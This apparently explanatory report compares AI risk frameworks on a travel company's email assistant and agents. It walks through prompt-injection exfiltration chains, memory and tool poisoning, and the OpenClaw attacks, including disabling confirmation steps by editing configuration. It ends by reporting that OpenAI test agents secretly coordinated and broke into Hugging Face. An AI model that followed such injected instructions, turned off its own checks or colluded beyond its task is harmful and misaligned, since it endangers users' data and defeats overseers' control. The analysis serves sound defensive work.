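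NIST assumes that an organisation already has the SP 800-53 controls for systems of moderate impact, and some of its additions for AI depend on them. For instance, preventing data from leaving a network extends a basic control on the network's boundary. A small company that adopted only the AI additions might filter its assistant's output but have no reliable record of who logs in to its servers. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption.

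The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft around the end of 2025, then postponed it to between April and June 2026, with the whole series due to be final in 2027. At the start of December 2026, the newest overlay text on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page was still the January outline, although the page recorded a change of name on 20 October. The generative AI volume is planned to follow an overview and the volume on predictive AI. The travel company can borrow ideas from the outline, but has no generative AI overlay to follow yet.

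### Where crosswalks go wrong

Several organisations publish crosswalks. One of the largest, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, came out on 1 September 2026 and links 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST, ISO and MITRE. Such a tool can save a security team days of searching, but it is less reliable as evidence that the team has dealt with a risk.

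Dhiman, who compared ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act, calls control-by-control crosswalks incomplete and in places misleading. The three documents differ in legal force, so similar passages matched in a table may not be equally binding. They also differ in what they govern (a management system, a risk management process, or an AI system and the companies responsible for it) and in how they define risk.

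The draft Cyber AI Profile includes informative references, which point readers to related entries in other documents, but some related entries call for different work. Under Defend, the profile matches the CSF outcome that an organisation understands and manages its legal, regulatory and contractual requirements with AML.M0005, an ATLAS mitigation about controlling access to stored models and data. The match makes some sense, because the accompanying advice concerns the privacy of sensitive data, which access controls help to protect. But a company can control access to its files without knowing what the law requires. The draft says organisations can use the references to see where they may already be achieving an outcome, so a company with access controls could wrongly conclude that it understands and manages its legal requirements.

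A crosswalk that links many items to many others has a different problem: the number of matches can overstate how well a risk is covered. In the Secure column, each of the first eight outcomes refers to the same entry on supply chains in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language model applications. These outcomes include understanding the organisation's mission, knowing its stakeholders and setting its risk tolerance. A count of matches would show eight for supply chain risk, but none of the eight outcomes requires checking a downloaded model, so a company could achieve them all and still install an impostor like PoisonGPT.

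The CSF has a separate category for supply chain risk, so the gap is in these eight matches and not necessarily in the whole profile. The count is misleading because a match usually means only that two entries have something in common. Let *R* be the set of tasks needed to manage a risk, and *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ the sets of tasks that the matched controls cover. A typical crosswalk records a match whenever a control covers at least one of the tasks:

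*C*ᵢ ∩ *R* ≠ ∅

The company needs to know whether the controls together cover all of them:

*R* ⊆ *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ

For compromised suppliers, the tasks might be to approve the supplier, verify the file, watch for changes and have a replacement ready. Eight controls that all help with approving the supplier would count as eight matches but leave the other three tasks undone, while one control that covered all four tasks would look weaker because it counts as a single match.

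Crosswalks also go out of date when one of their documents changes. OWASP published its crosswalk six weeks before the final text of ISO/IEC 27090 appeared. The problem is worse when a crosswalk covers a law. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who map accountability measures to the EU AI Act, state that the Act's obligations for high-risk systems have applied since 2 August 2026. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. A compliance officer who used the wrong table could be off by 16 months about when a legal duty begins.

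## How would an organisation use all three on one system, and can it measure the risk?

A company can avoid most of the problems with crosswalks by starting from one system and using each framework for a different part of the work. Suppose the travel company gives its 200 employees an assistant that reads their email and can send replies in their names. The figures in this example are illustrative.

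### From context to a register entry

The company starts with the AI RMF. Under Map, it notes that staff mailboxes contain hotel contracts, salary letters and password resets as well as routine enquiries. People who get a reply will assume an employee wrote it, and anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to the model. Under Govern, the company makes the operations director accountable for the assistant and gives the IT manager authority to switch it off. Before testing, the board also sets a risk tolerance, which is that the chance of the assistant sending a confidential document to an outsider must stay below 5% a year.

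The security team then uses ATLAS to write down how such a leak could happen.

| Tactic | What the attacker does | How the company could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns from a job advertisement which assistant the company uses | Leave product names out of advertisements |
| Resource Development | Registers a web domain that resembles a partner hotel's | Watch for lookalike domains |
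| Initial Access | Emails an employee a price list with a hidden instruction | Keep messages from unknown senders away from the assistant |
| Execution | Gets the model to obey the instruction | Remove hidden text from incoming email |
| Collection | Has the assistant search the mailbox for contracts | Limit searches to recent messages |
| Exfiltration | Has the assistant attach a contract to its reply | Block attachments in automatic replies |

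Unlike EchoLeak, this attack works without the employee asking the assistant anything, because the assistant reads each message as it arrives. The scenario is specific enough for testers to reproduce, which a register entry reading only "prompt injection" would not be.

ATLAS does not help the company choose between the six measures, so for that it follows ISO/IEC 42001. It decides to remove hidden text and limit searches. It keeps attachments because staff want the assistant to send itineraries, and it lets in unknown senders because most new customers are unknown senders. Testers then send the assistant 300 malicious emails, and none succeeds. ISO does not prescribe a layout for the record, but the finished entry in the company's risk register could look like this:

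| Field | Entry | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| System | Email assistant, 200 staff mailboxes; reads, searches and replies | AI RMF |
| Risk owner | Operations director | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Tolerance | Under 5% chance a year of a confidential document reaching an outsider | AI RMF |
| Scenario | Hidden instruction in an outsider's email makes the assistant reply with a contract | ATLAS, July 2026 |
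| Treatment | Remove hidden text; limit searches to the past 30 days | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Responsible for treatment | IT manager | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Evidence | 300 test attacks, no successes | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Remaining risk | Likelihood 1 (rare) × impact 4 (major) = 4 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Acceptance | Operations director, until the model or its tools change, or for six months at most | ISO/IEC 42001 |

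An auditor would find an owner, a treatment, a test and an approval, but the 300 tests do not support the word "rare".

### What 300 failed attacks can show

As with the customer assistant, if 300 independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is about 1%, because (1 − *p*)^300 equals 5% when *p* is 0.0099. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero.

Next, the company estimates that 500 hostile emails a year will reach the assistant. If the success rate is at the upper bound, the chance that at least one works is

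1 − (1 − 0.0099)^500 ≈ 0.99

The 99% figure is a worst case, not a forecast. Someone who considered every success rate equally likely before the test would now put the chance of a leak within the year at about 62%. Both figures are far above the board's limit.

To find the success rate that would meet the limit, the company sets the annual chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

1 − (1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05

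*p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/500) ≈ 0.000103, or about 1 in 9,750

Finally, it works out how many failed attacks would be enough to show a rate that low:

(1 − 0.000103)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000103) ≈ 29,200

Together, the two steps mean the company needs about 58 failed test attacks (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95) for every hostile email it expects in a year.

| Test attacks, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Worst-case chance of a leak in a year |
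|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14% |
| 29,200 | 0.01% | 5% |

If one of the 29,200 attacks succeeds, the company will presumably fix the weakness. Strictly speaking, it then has to start counting again, because the earlier attacks tested the system as it was before the fix.

The company can also reduce the number of hostile emails that reach the model. Its 300 tests would be enough if that number were five a year instead of 500. Restricting the assistant to known senders might bring the number close to five, though an attacker who takes over a partner hotel's account would still get through.

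Employees could also approve each reply before it goes out. If they catch nine bad replies in ten, the worst-case success rate falls to 0.1% and the annual chance of a leak falls to 39%, which is still too high. Busy employees may also approve replies without reading them. Blocking attachments would stop this attack whatever the model did, but the attacker could ask for the contract's text in the body of the reply.

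### Why attackers who adapt break the calculation

Software can generate and send 29,200 test emails fairly easily, but it is much harder to make them independent of one another and similar to what real attackers will send.

Suppose the 300 test emails consist of ten ideas with 30 variations of each. If all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has run only ten independent tests. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, rather than 1%.

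Statisticians have methods for data grouped this way. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, a NIST publication highlights one family of them, generalized linear mixed models, for estimating how well AI performs. Such a model can allow the success rate to vary between groups of related tests. It can quantify uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods, but only if the analyst specifies it correctly. It also can't add test ideas that none of the testers thought of.

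Real attackers also learn from failure. Suppose an attacker starts with a success rate of 1 in 9,750, which would satisfy the board, and studies the assistant's replies so that each attempt is 10% more likely to work than the last. Within 50 attempts, the attacker has about an 11% chance of at least one success. If the attempts were independent and the success rate stayed the same, the chance would be 0.5%.

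An attacker may be able to buy the same assistant and test thousands of emails on their own copy, which MITRE would class as AI Attack Staging. They could then send the company only one that works. The company's logs would show a single hostile email, with a success rate close to 100%.

Dependence between attacks can also make a leak less likely but more damaging. If all 500 hostile emails are copies of one message, and the assistant reacts to every copy the same way, a 1% success rate means a 1% chance that they all work. The average number of leaks a year is still about five, but the company would have either none or 500.

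The company could get more realistic evidence by giving skilled testers a copy of the assistant for a week, letting them see its replies and recording how long they take to break it. If they fail, the company learns that a week was not enough for those testers. The test gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take, but not the probability of one in a given year.

### What a five-by-five grid leaves out

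Many organisations would skip this arithmetic and use a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The travel company's "1 × 4 = 4" comes from a grid with these levels:

| Level | Likelihood in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under €1,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over €1 million |

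The test results are compatible with an annual likelihood anywhere from zero to 99%, so the likelihood level could be anywhere from 1 to 5 and the risk score anywhere from 4 to 20. The register shows only a score of 4, so a manager reading it cannot tell whether the security team has strong evidence that leaks are rare or just hasn't seen one yet.

The grid also cannot show whether the risk is within the board's 5% limit, because that limit falls in the middle of level 2. A 2% risk and a 9% risk get the same score, although the board would accept only the first.

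Multiplying the levels can even put risks in the wrong order. An event with an 11% chance and a cost of €11,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9. One with a 9% chance and a cost of €900,000 scores 2 × 4 = 8, so it ranks lower. Yet its average annual cost is €81,000, compared with €1,210 for the first event.

A grid is still useful for a first discussion, since people from different departments can fill it in within an hour and find out where they disagree. For the final record, the company could replace the score with a range, the evidence behind it and the main assumptions:

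"The chance of a leak in a year is between 0 and 99%, based on 300 failed attacks and 500 hostile emails a year, and assuming that attempts are independent. This does not show that the risk is within tolerance."

With that wording, the operations director could no longer accept the risk as "rare". The company would have to restrict the assistant further, or the board would have to raise its limit openly.

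NIST also encourages organisations to describe technology risks in terms that executives can compare with other risks. A draft by Witte (2026), *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, explains how the risk registers of individual systems and departments can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft covers AI alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, and promotes describing risk scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms. If each leak cost €200,000, the assistant's range would be from zero to about €1 million a year. A director can compare that with the cost of delaying the launch, as long as the company reports the whole range, not just the midpoint.

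### CORTEX and other scoring methods

Some researchers want to replace the grid with a more detailed score. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORTEX* that the AI RMF describes what to do about risk but includes no formal method for quantifying it. Their method sorts AI failures into 29 groups, such as prompt injection and training data poisoning, and scores each group in five layers.

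The first layer combines likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*), each on a scale from 0 to 5:

*U* = 1 − e^(−*k* × *L* × *I*)

The constant *k* sets how steeply the score rises. Later layers adjust for the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical weaknesses, public exposure and the risk left after safeguards. The last layer recalculates the score 10,000 times with slightly different inputs and gives the spread of the results.

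The likelihood score is based on incident counts in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Groups in the top quarter get a 5. Prompt injection has 42 incidents, the third-highest count, so it would get a 5 whether or not a company's assistant reads email from strangers. The later layers can correct for this, but their values depend on judgement. The incident count, like the ATLAS case studies, is also weak evidence of how often attacks succeed.

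The treatment of impact is weaker still. Muhammad and colleagues start with an impact score of 4 for every group, then adjust it using other sources. One of their rules assigns a 3 to incidents that another database marks as high severity, so a high-severity rating would lower the score. This may be a misprint, but a company that followed the rule literally would rank its risks wrongly.

The formula also separates risks poorly. Muhammad and colleagues suggest a *k* of 4 or 5 for a more aggressive score. With *k* = 4, the lowest non-zero product of *L* and *I*, which is 1, already scores 0.98, so the user must rescale the product before the formula can separate risks. Dividing it by 25 helps, but the curve still flattens towards the top, so halving the original product from 20 to 10 lowers the score only from 0.96 to 0.80. A curve of this shape amplifies low-risk combinations more than high-risk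 ones, which is the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues say it does.

The 10,000 recalculations do not add evidence either. They vary likelihood by at most 10% in each direction, so a 4 becomes a value between 3.6 and 4.4. But the email assistant's tests could not rule out any of the five likelihood levels. A narrow spread in the output would mostly reflect the narrow range chosen for the input.

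CORTEX has a larger empirical basis than a manager's guess. Muhammad and colleagues report that they manually assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to a group, although the counts in their table add up to only 624. To find out whether the score predicts harm, researchers would need to score a few hundred systems, wait a year or two and check whether the systems with higher scores had more incidents. Irigoyen and colleagues find that this kind of validation is scarce across the field, and that current methods are often theoretical or limited to one domain and lack comprehensive testing across organisations.

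A score can still help decide how much scrutiny a project gets. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a Canadian questionnaire that federal projects have had to complete since 2019 before automating a decision about people. It has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and places each project on one of four levels. A project at the lowest level needs basic documentation, while one at the highest needs outside reviewers, a human who can override the system and a new certification every year. The government can run such a scheme without knowing the probability of harm, as long as riskier projects are generally placed on higher levels.

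### What to do without an accepted metric

The AI RMF does not require a number for every risk. The organisation records the risks it cannot measure and considers ways to track those that have no good metric yet (Measure 3.2). NIST also expects it to consult experts and users about the measurement results.

For the email assistant, the company would record that it has no reliable probability for an attack by someone who adapts to its defences. It could track signs of change, such as how many hidden instructions the filter removes each month and how many odd replies employees report. It could also plant a fake contract in a few mailboxes and set an alarm for any message that contains text from it. None of these would show how likely a leak is. A sudden rise in blocked instructions could mean more attacks or a better filter, so someone would have to investigate.

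Test methods are still developing. When NIST released a draft on automated tests of language models (AI 800-2) in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A network of government institutes, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice at a meeting in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members at the meeting still had open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, such as the email assistant.

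### Measuring uplift

Attack tests measure how often an assistant fails, but not uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person can do. For example, a dishonest employee might use the email assistant to imitate a colleague's writing style while the assistant works as designed.

NIST announced an initial public draft on this subject, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the recommendations could still change. Other researchers have already met several of the difficulties that any guidance on uplift will have to address.

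One difficulty is that "uplift" has more than one meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that safety researchers use the word mainly for gains in ability that could create danger, while others use it for any change in performance. It recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the group of people and the comparison instead. For example, the travel company might test how many convincing fraudulent emails office workers can write in an hour with its assistant, compared with office workers who have only a search engine.

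In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to the two groups by chance. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average results.

Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If 12 of 20 people complete a task with the assistant and 8 of 20 complete it without, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50 points, so the assistant could have made people less likely to succeed. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points would require nearly 100 people in each group.

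The task also has to be difficult enough to leave room for a model to help. In trial runs for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory procedure. The researchers suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples. Access to a model can also hinder people. Some volunteers with AI became confused because the model gave them false details about the equipment.

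These researchers concluded that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical power, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from them. Watching where people get stuck can reveal things that an average hides. But a developer deciding whether to release a model faces a yes-or-no question, and a description of 20 volunteers will not show whether the risk is within the developer's tolerance.

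Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and found two emerging solutions: shared libraries of standard tasks, and evaluation systems that track versions. Standard tasks would make it easier to compare studies. Version records would show which model the participants used, even if the supplier replaced it during a study.

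## Do the frameworks cover AI agents?

The email assistant is a simple agent, because it searches mailboxes and sends replies without waiting for a person. NIST, NSA and CISA note in their October guidance that a larger system may contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

Suppose the travel company builds a larger system to handle cancelled flights. One agent, the orchestrator, reads the customer's message and divides the job between a booking agent, which finds another flight, and a payment agent, which refunds the difference. The agents also store details about each customer, such as a nut allergy, so that customers don't have to repeat them.

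### What changes when a model can act

When a model can use tools, its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads them. If a hidden line in an email fools a chatbot, an employee may catch the bad answer, but a payment agent fooled by the same line will already have sent the money. An attacker can also tamper with the tool itself. Agents choose between tools by reading their descriptions, so a false description can steer an agent even if the tool's code is sound. MITRE's July data file lists three parts of a tool that an attacker can poison: its description, its code and the answers it returns.

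Agents need passwords or access tokens (digital keys to an account) to use their tools. If the company keeps these in a configuration file, a thief who reads the file gets into every connected account. An attacker who can only send messages to the agent may ask it to search shared documents and chat channels, where employees often leave passwords.

Memory makes a successful attack last longer. Suppose one hostile email in 100 works and 500 arrive each year. Without memory, about five conversations a year are compromised. If the agent has memory, the first success, which comes after about ten weeks on average, could plant a note such as "this customer's refunds go to the following account" that affects every later conversation with that customer. Memory also helps attackers get round some defences. An agent may refuse to use its tools while a stranger's text is in its context, so the attacker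 writes an instruction that takes effect only at the user's next request.

Messages between agents can hide where an instruction came from. If a stranger's email tricks the orchestrator into issuing a refund request, the payment agent receives an ordinary request from an agent whose instructions it normally follows. A filter that looks for hidden text in emails would not flag that request.

The table below uses "named" and "general" as in the earlier crosswalk. The marks for ISO/IEC 27090 are based on the main threats that ISO27001security lists.

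| What the agent has | Attack | AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 and 27090 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Makes the agent misuse a tool, or corrupts the tool | General, under prompt injection and the value chain | General, under supplier controls and prompt injection | Named |
| Stored credentials | Steals them from the agent's files or through its tools | General, under information security | General, under risk assessment | Named |
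| Lasting memory | Plants a false fact or an instruction | General, under prompt injection and data poisoning | General, under poisoning and prompt injection | Named |
| Messages from other agents | Uses one agent to mislead another | General, under prompt injection | General, under prompt injection | General, under prompt injection and Lateral Movement |

The general outcomes still apply to agents. Under the AI RMF, for example, someone must be able to switch the system off. But the framework does not mention that the travel company's payment agent might keep working through its queue after someone switches off the orchestrator. The company has to find such problems in its own tests.

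### The agent techniques in ATLAS

One of the agent techniques that MITRE and Zenity added in autumn 2025 is stealing data through an agent's own tools. Zenity explains that the attacker gets the agent to put the stolen information into an action that looks legitimate, such as sending an email or updating a customer record.

More followed over the next few months. This selection comes from the July data file:

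| Technique | Created | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | 29 October 2025 | Leaves a malicious prompt in a support ticket or shared file for an AI system to find | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | 25 November 2025 | Has the agent look for passwords in the sources it can search | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | 25 November 2025 | Plants false data or instructions in a source that the agent trusts | Feasible |
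| AI Agent Clickbait | 25 November 2025 | Designs a web page that tricks a browsing agent into clicking a button or copying code | Demonstrated |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 25 November 2025 | Uses the agent's tools to delete files | Realized |
| AI Service API | 24 December 2025 | Hides commands in normal traffic to an AI service | Realized |
| Deploy AI Agent | 28 January 2026 | Launches an agent inside the victim's network | Realized |
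| AI Agent | 30 January 2026 | Uses the victim's own agent to fetch and carry out commands | Demonstrated |
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | 30 March 2026 | Publishes an honest component, waits until people rely on it, then sends out a malicious update | Realized |

The AI Service API technique is based on a real backdoor, SesameOp, which received its commands through an OpenAI API. According to Zenity, this let the attackers hide their communications in normal-looking traffic instead of running their own control server. A company that uses the same AI service would find this traffic hard to block, because doing so would also disable the company's own software.

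AI Agent Clickbait targets AI agents that browse the web on a person's behalf. In a hypothetical example from Zenity, an agent researching suppliers reads a page with instructions in its metadata, which human visitors don't normally see. The agent follows them by downloading a file and starting an internal tool to process it. Training employees to spot suspicious links would not help, because no employee opens the page.

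A security team that filters the matrix for "Agentic AI" will miss some relevant techniques. MITRE labels Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of an isolated environment, only as "Enterprise", although the entry's example is about changing an agent's configuration. A June 2026 entry on stolen browser cookies has only the label "Predictive AI", but its description mentions AI agents' control panels. The team should also search the descriptions for "agent".

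A company can also know about an attack technique without being able to test for it. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's partners have begun writing software that reproduces attacks, and that the initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. A company with several cooperating agents will probably have to write many of its own tests for now.

### The OpenClaw investigation

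OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across a user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that other people share online. In early 2026, security researchers published a series of attacks on it, and MITRE (2026) released an investigation of four of them on 9 February.

| Date | What researchers did | What they gained |
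|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container (an isolated environment) |
| 26 January | Shared a skill with a malicious prompt hidden inside | The ability to run any code on the computers of people who used the skill |
| 1 February | Built a web link that changed the agent's settings when a user clicked it | Control of the user's computer, outside the isolated environment |
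| 3 February | Put a hidden instruction on a web page for the agent to read | Lasting control of the agent from a remote server |

In the 3 February case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer created a web page with text that imitated the control markers OpenClaw uses to separate the parts of a model's input. The model therefore treated the text as more than ordinary web content and called a tool that could run commands without restriction. A script planted further instructions in the agent's future system prompts, and from then on the attacker could send new orders through a server. The page gave the attacker access, execution, persistence, and command and control, which are four separate columns of the ATLAS matrix.

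MITRE broke each case down into ATLAS techniques and joined them in a graph of possible attack paths. It then looked for techniques that came up repeatedly. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these chokepoints, because blocking one can interrupt several attacks. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

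"Likeliest" is too strong for this result, because all four cases were discoveries or demonstrations by researchers, who choose attacks that are new and interesting. MITRE also proposes using a technique's maturity as a stand-in for its likelihood, but neither the maturity labels nor the graph can show how often criminals use a technique.

The researchers exploited flaws in the sharing site to make their skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. MITRE does not say how many of those downloads came from real users. The case shows that a download count is poor evidence that a skill is safe.

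MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, and its table pairs the attacks with mitigations. Some of the weaknesses in the table could occur in any agent, such as OpenClaw's practice of storing web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same memory without recording how far to trust each one or when it should expire. MITRE's suggestions include hardening the memory, separating the agent's components and keeping logs. The travel company could likewise record the source of every note and delete notes from strangers after a day.

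MITRE lists the mitigation for three techniques only as "Still Under Investigation": malicious links, escape to the host computer, and changes to the agent's configuration. The lack of a mitigation for configuration changes is a serious omission because MITRE lists them among the most common techniques. In the attack of 1 February, the attacker changed the configuration to turn off the step in which a user confirms an action. Until MITRE has a specific answer, a company can apply ordinary least privilege by storing the configuration where the agent has no permission to change it.

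### Three alleged gaps

In a March 2026 draft, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that ATLAS does not cover movement between agents, hijacked orchestrators, or credentials that agents pass down a chain. But the draft uses the counts from ATLAS version 5.0.0, and Vectra AI dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026, so each claim needs checking against the newer entries.

The claim about movement is largely out of date, because MITRE created the Lateral Movement tactic in October 2025, five months before the draft. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The definition is less helpful once an attacker has captured an agent and it starts writing to other agents that trust it. A tester could record this as indirect prompt injection, but would have to add a note that the message came from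 inside the system.

Hijacked orchestrators are mostly covered too. An orchestrator is usually an agent itself, and the AI Agent entry describes how an attacker can take over an agent with prompt injection and keep control by changing its memory or configuration. A hijacked orchestrator is more dangerous than a hijacked booking agent because it can misdirect every agent below it, and the company's own risk assessment should reflect that. If ordinary software rather than a model coordinates the agents, an attack on it may be a conventional intrusion, which ATT&CK describes in more detail.

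The claim about credentials is the best supported. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* covers attackers who use access tokens to move through a network, and other entries cover the theft of passwords and cookies. In all of these, the attacker obtains a credential. But if the orchestrator gives the payment agent a token valid for any refund when the job is a single refund of €80, an attacker can mislead the agent into paying out €5,000 without seeing the token.

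ATLAS can record the false refund as misuse of the agent's tools, but the token's overly broad permissions are a design fault, not something the attacker did. MITRE deals with such faults through mitigations that limit an agent's permissions. The travel company could issue a token that covers one booking and one amount and expires after ten minutes. Someone still has to check that each agent passes on no more authority than the next one needs, and a list of attack techniques is poorly suited to that check.

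### NIST's draft taxonomy and the agent profiles

NIST has also been collecting views on agents. In March 2026, the think tank FDD sent NIST's AI centre a public comment, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It said that agents could greatly speed up the federal government's work, but called for due consideration of their dangers.

The most substantial result so far is SP 2400-102 E2026, the November draft in which Vassilev and colleagues refocus their taxonomy on attacks against agents. Two of its five authors work for NIST, and the others are from Northeastern University, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute.

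NIST says the draft's new index of attacks on agents allows "fine-grain referencing", which means other documents can cite a specific attack. This could matter a good deal for the control overlays. For example, once an attack on an agent's memory has its own entry, NIST can link it to controls on who may write to that memory.

The draft still starts from the attacker, so an agent that causes harm with no attacker involved does not fit easily. The text may also change after comments close on 18 December. A company can use the draft to look for attacks it has missed, but should not yet use the new index to number the entries in its risk register.

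NIST's taxonomy describes attacks, while a profile of the AI RMF would set out what an organisation should do about agents under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Madkour, Newman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). They argue that risk management centred on a single model cannot deal adequately with systems that make independent decisions and pursue their own goals. The launch notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, adds that agents share many risks with other advanced AI, which is a good reason to extend the AI RMF instead of starting again.

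The Berkeley profile covers both attacks and risks with no outside attacker, such as agents that collude or undermine human oversight. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) agrees that these risks are real but objects that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address" and that the profile still rests on an approach designed for single models.

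The OpenClaw cases support part of this objection. A confirmation step gives little protection if a manipulated agent can switch it off, and the same would be true of a kill switch that depends on a file the agent can edit. But the agent can't change every control. The travel company's bank can refuse any refund above €100, and an administrator can cancel the payment agent's access token from a separate system. When the company applies the profile, it should check whether the agent could change each control.

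The Berkeley profile is not a NIST publication. NIST's successor to version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still a draft, so a company that wants a profile for AI agents has to rely on outside researchers for now.

### How fast the documents change

| Document | Main dates | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 18 months with updates between June 2021 and October 2025; monthly releases by May 2026 | About every three months, then monthly |
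| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Drafts in October 2019 and March 2023; editions in 2024 and March 2025; new draft in November 2026 | One to several years |
| AI RMF | Version 1.0 in January 2023; draft of version 2.0 in December 2026 | Almost four years to a draft |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Work began in September 2022; published in October 2026 | Four years to publish, then a review within five |

If new attacks appear at a steady rate, the average time before a document can include one is roughly

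average wait ≈ *T*/2 + *d*

where *T* is the time between editions and *d* is the time from the last change of text to publication. Leaving *d* aside, the wait is about two weeks for a monthly catalogue, ten months for a document that comes out every 20 months, and two and a half years for one that changes every five years. In practice *d* is also longer for the slower documents, because more people have to read and approve them.

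MITRE published its analysis of the OpenClaw case six days after the latest of the four attacks. That speed was useful, but entries may be incomplete or change soon afterwards. In February, MITRE rated the destruction of data through an agent's tools as "Demonstrated", but by July the label was "Realized". The technique called "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" in the February report is "Prompt Infiltration" in the July file. Anyone who searches for the old name could conclude that MITRE had deleted the technique, so test reports should give its identifier (AML.T0093) as well as its name.

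NIST takes longer because it reviews the research literature, consults experts and invites public comments. This gives other organisations definitions that they can build on for a year or more, but the process can be so slow that a draft is never finished. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was a first draft, and four of its five authors worked for MITRE. NIST never finalised it, and replaced it with a new draft in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already on the market. Later editions came faster, and NIST can correct small errors between them, as it did on 1 April when it posted a corrected copy of Vassilev and colleagues' March 2025 edition.

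ISO's slow pace suits contracts and audits, which need a stable text. The hotel chain and the travel company can agree on ISO/IEC 42001 knowing that its requirements will not change halfway through a three-year certificate. The slow pace is a bigger problem for ISO/IEC 27090 because it describes particular attacks. An attack on agents that researchers discover this winter could be missing from it until 2031.

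ISO/IEC 42001 goes out of date more slowly because it names no attacks. Giving an agent a memory or a payment tool would surely count as a significant change that calls for a new risk assessment, and the travel company can use the latest ATLAS release in that assessment. The company's contract with the agent's supplier could require tests against the release current on the day of testing, so that the contract doesn't need monthly revision.

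## What do the frameworks offer when the model itself is the source of harm?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site from the PoisonGPT case. No person told them to, and no attacker had hidden an instruction. The break-in is difficult for the frameworks to address because much of their security material describes what attackers do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

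Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

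OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into software and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these later attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on their message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

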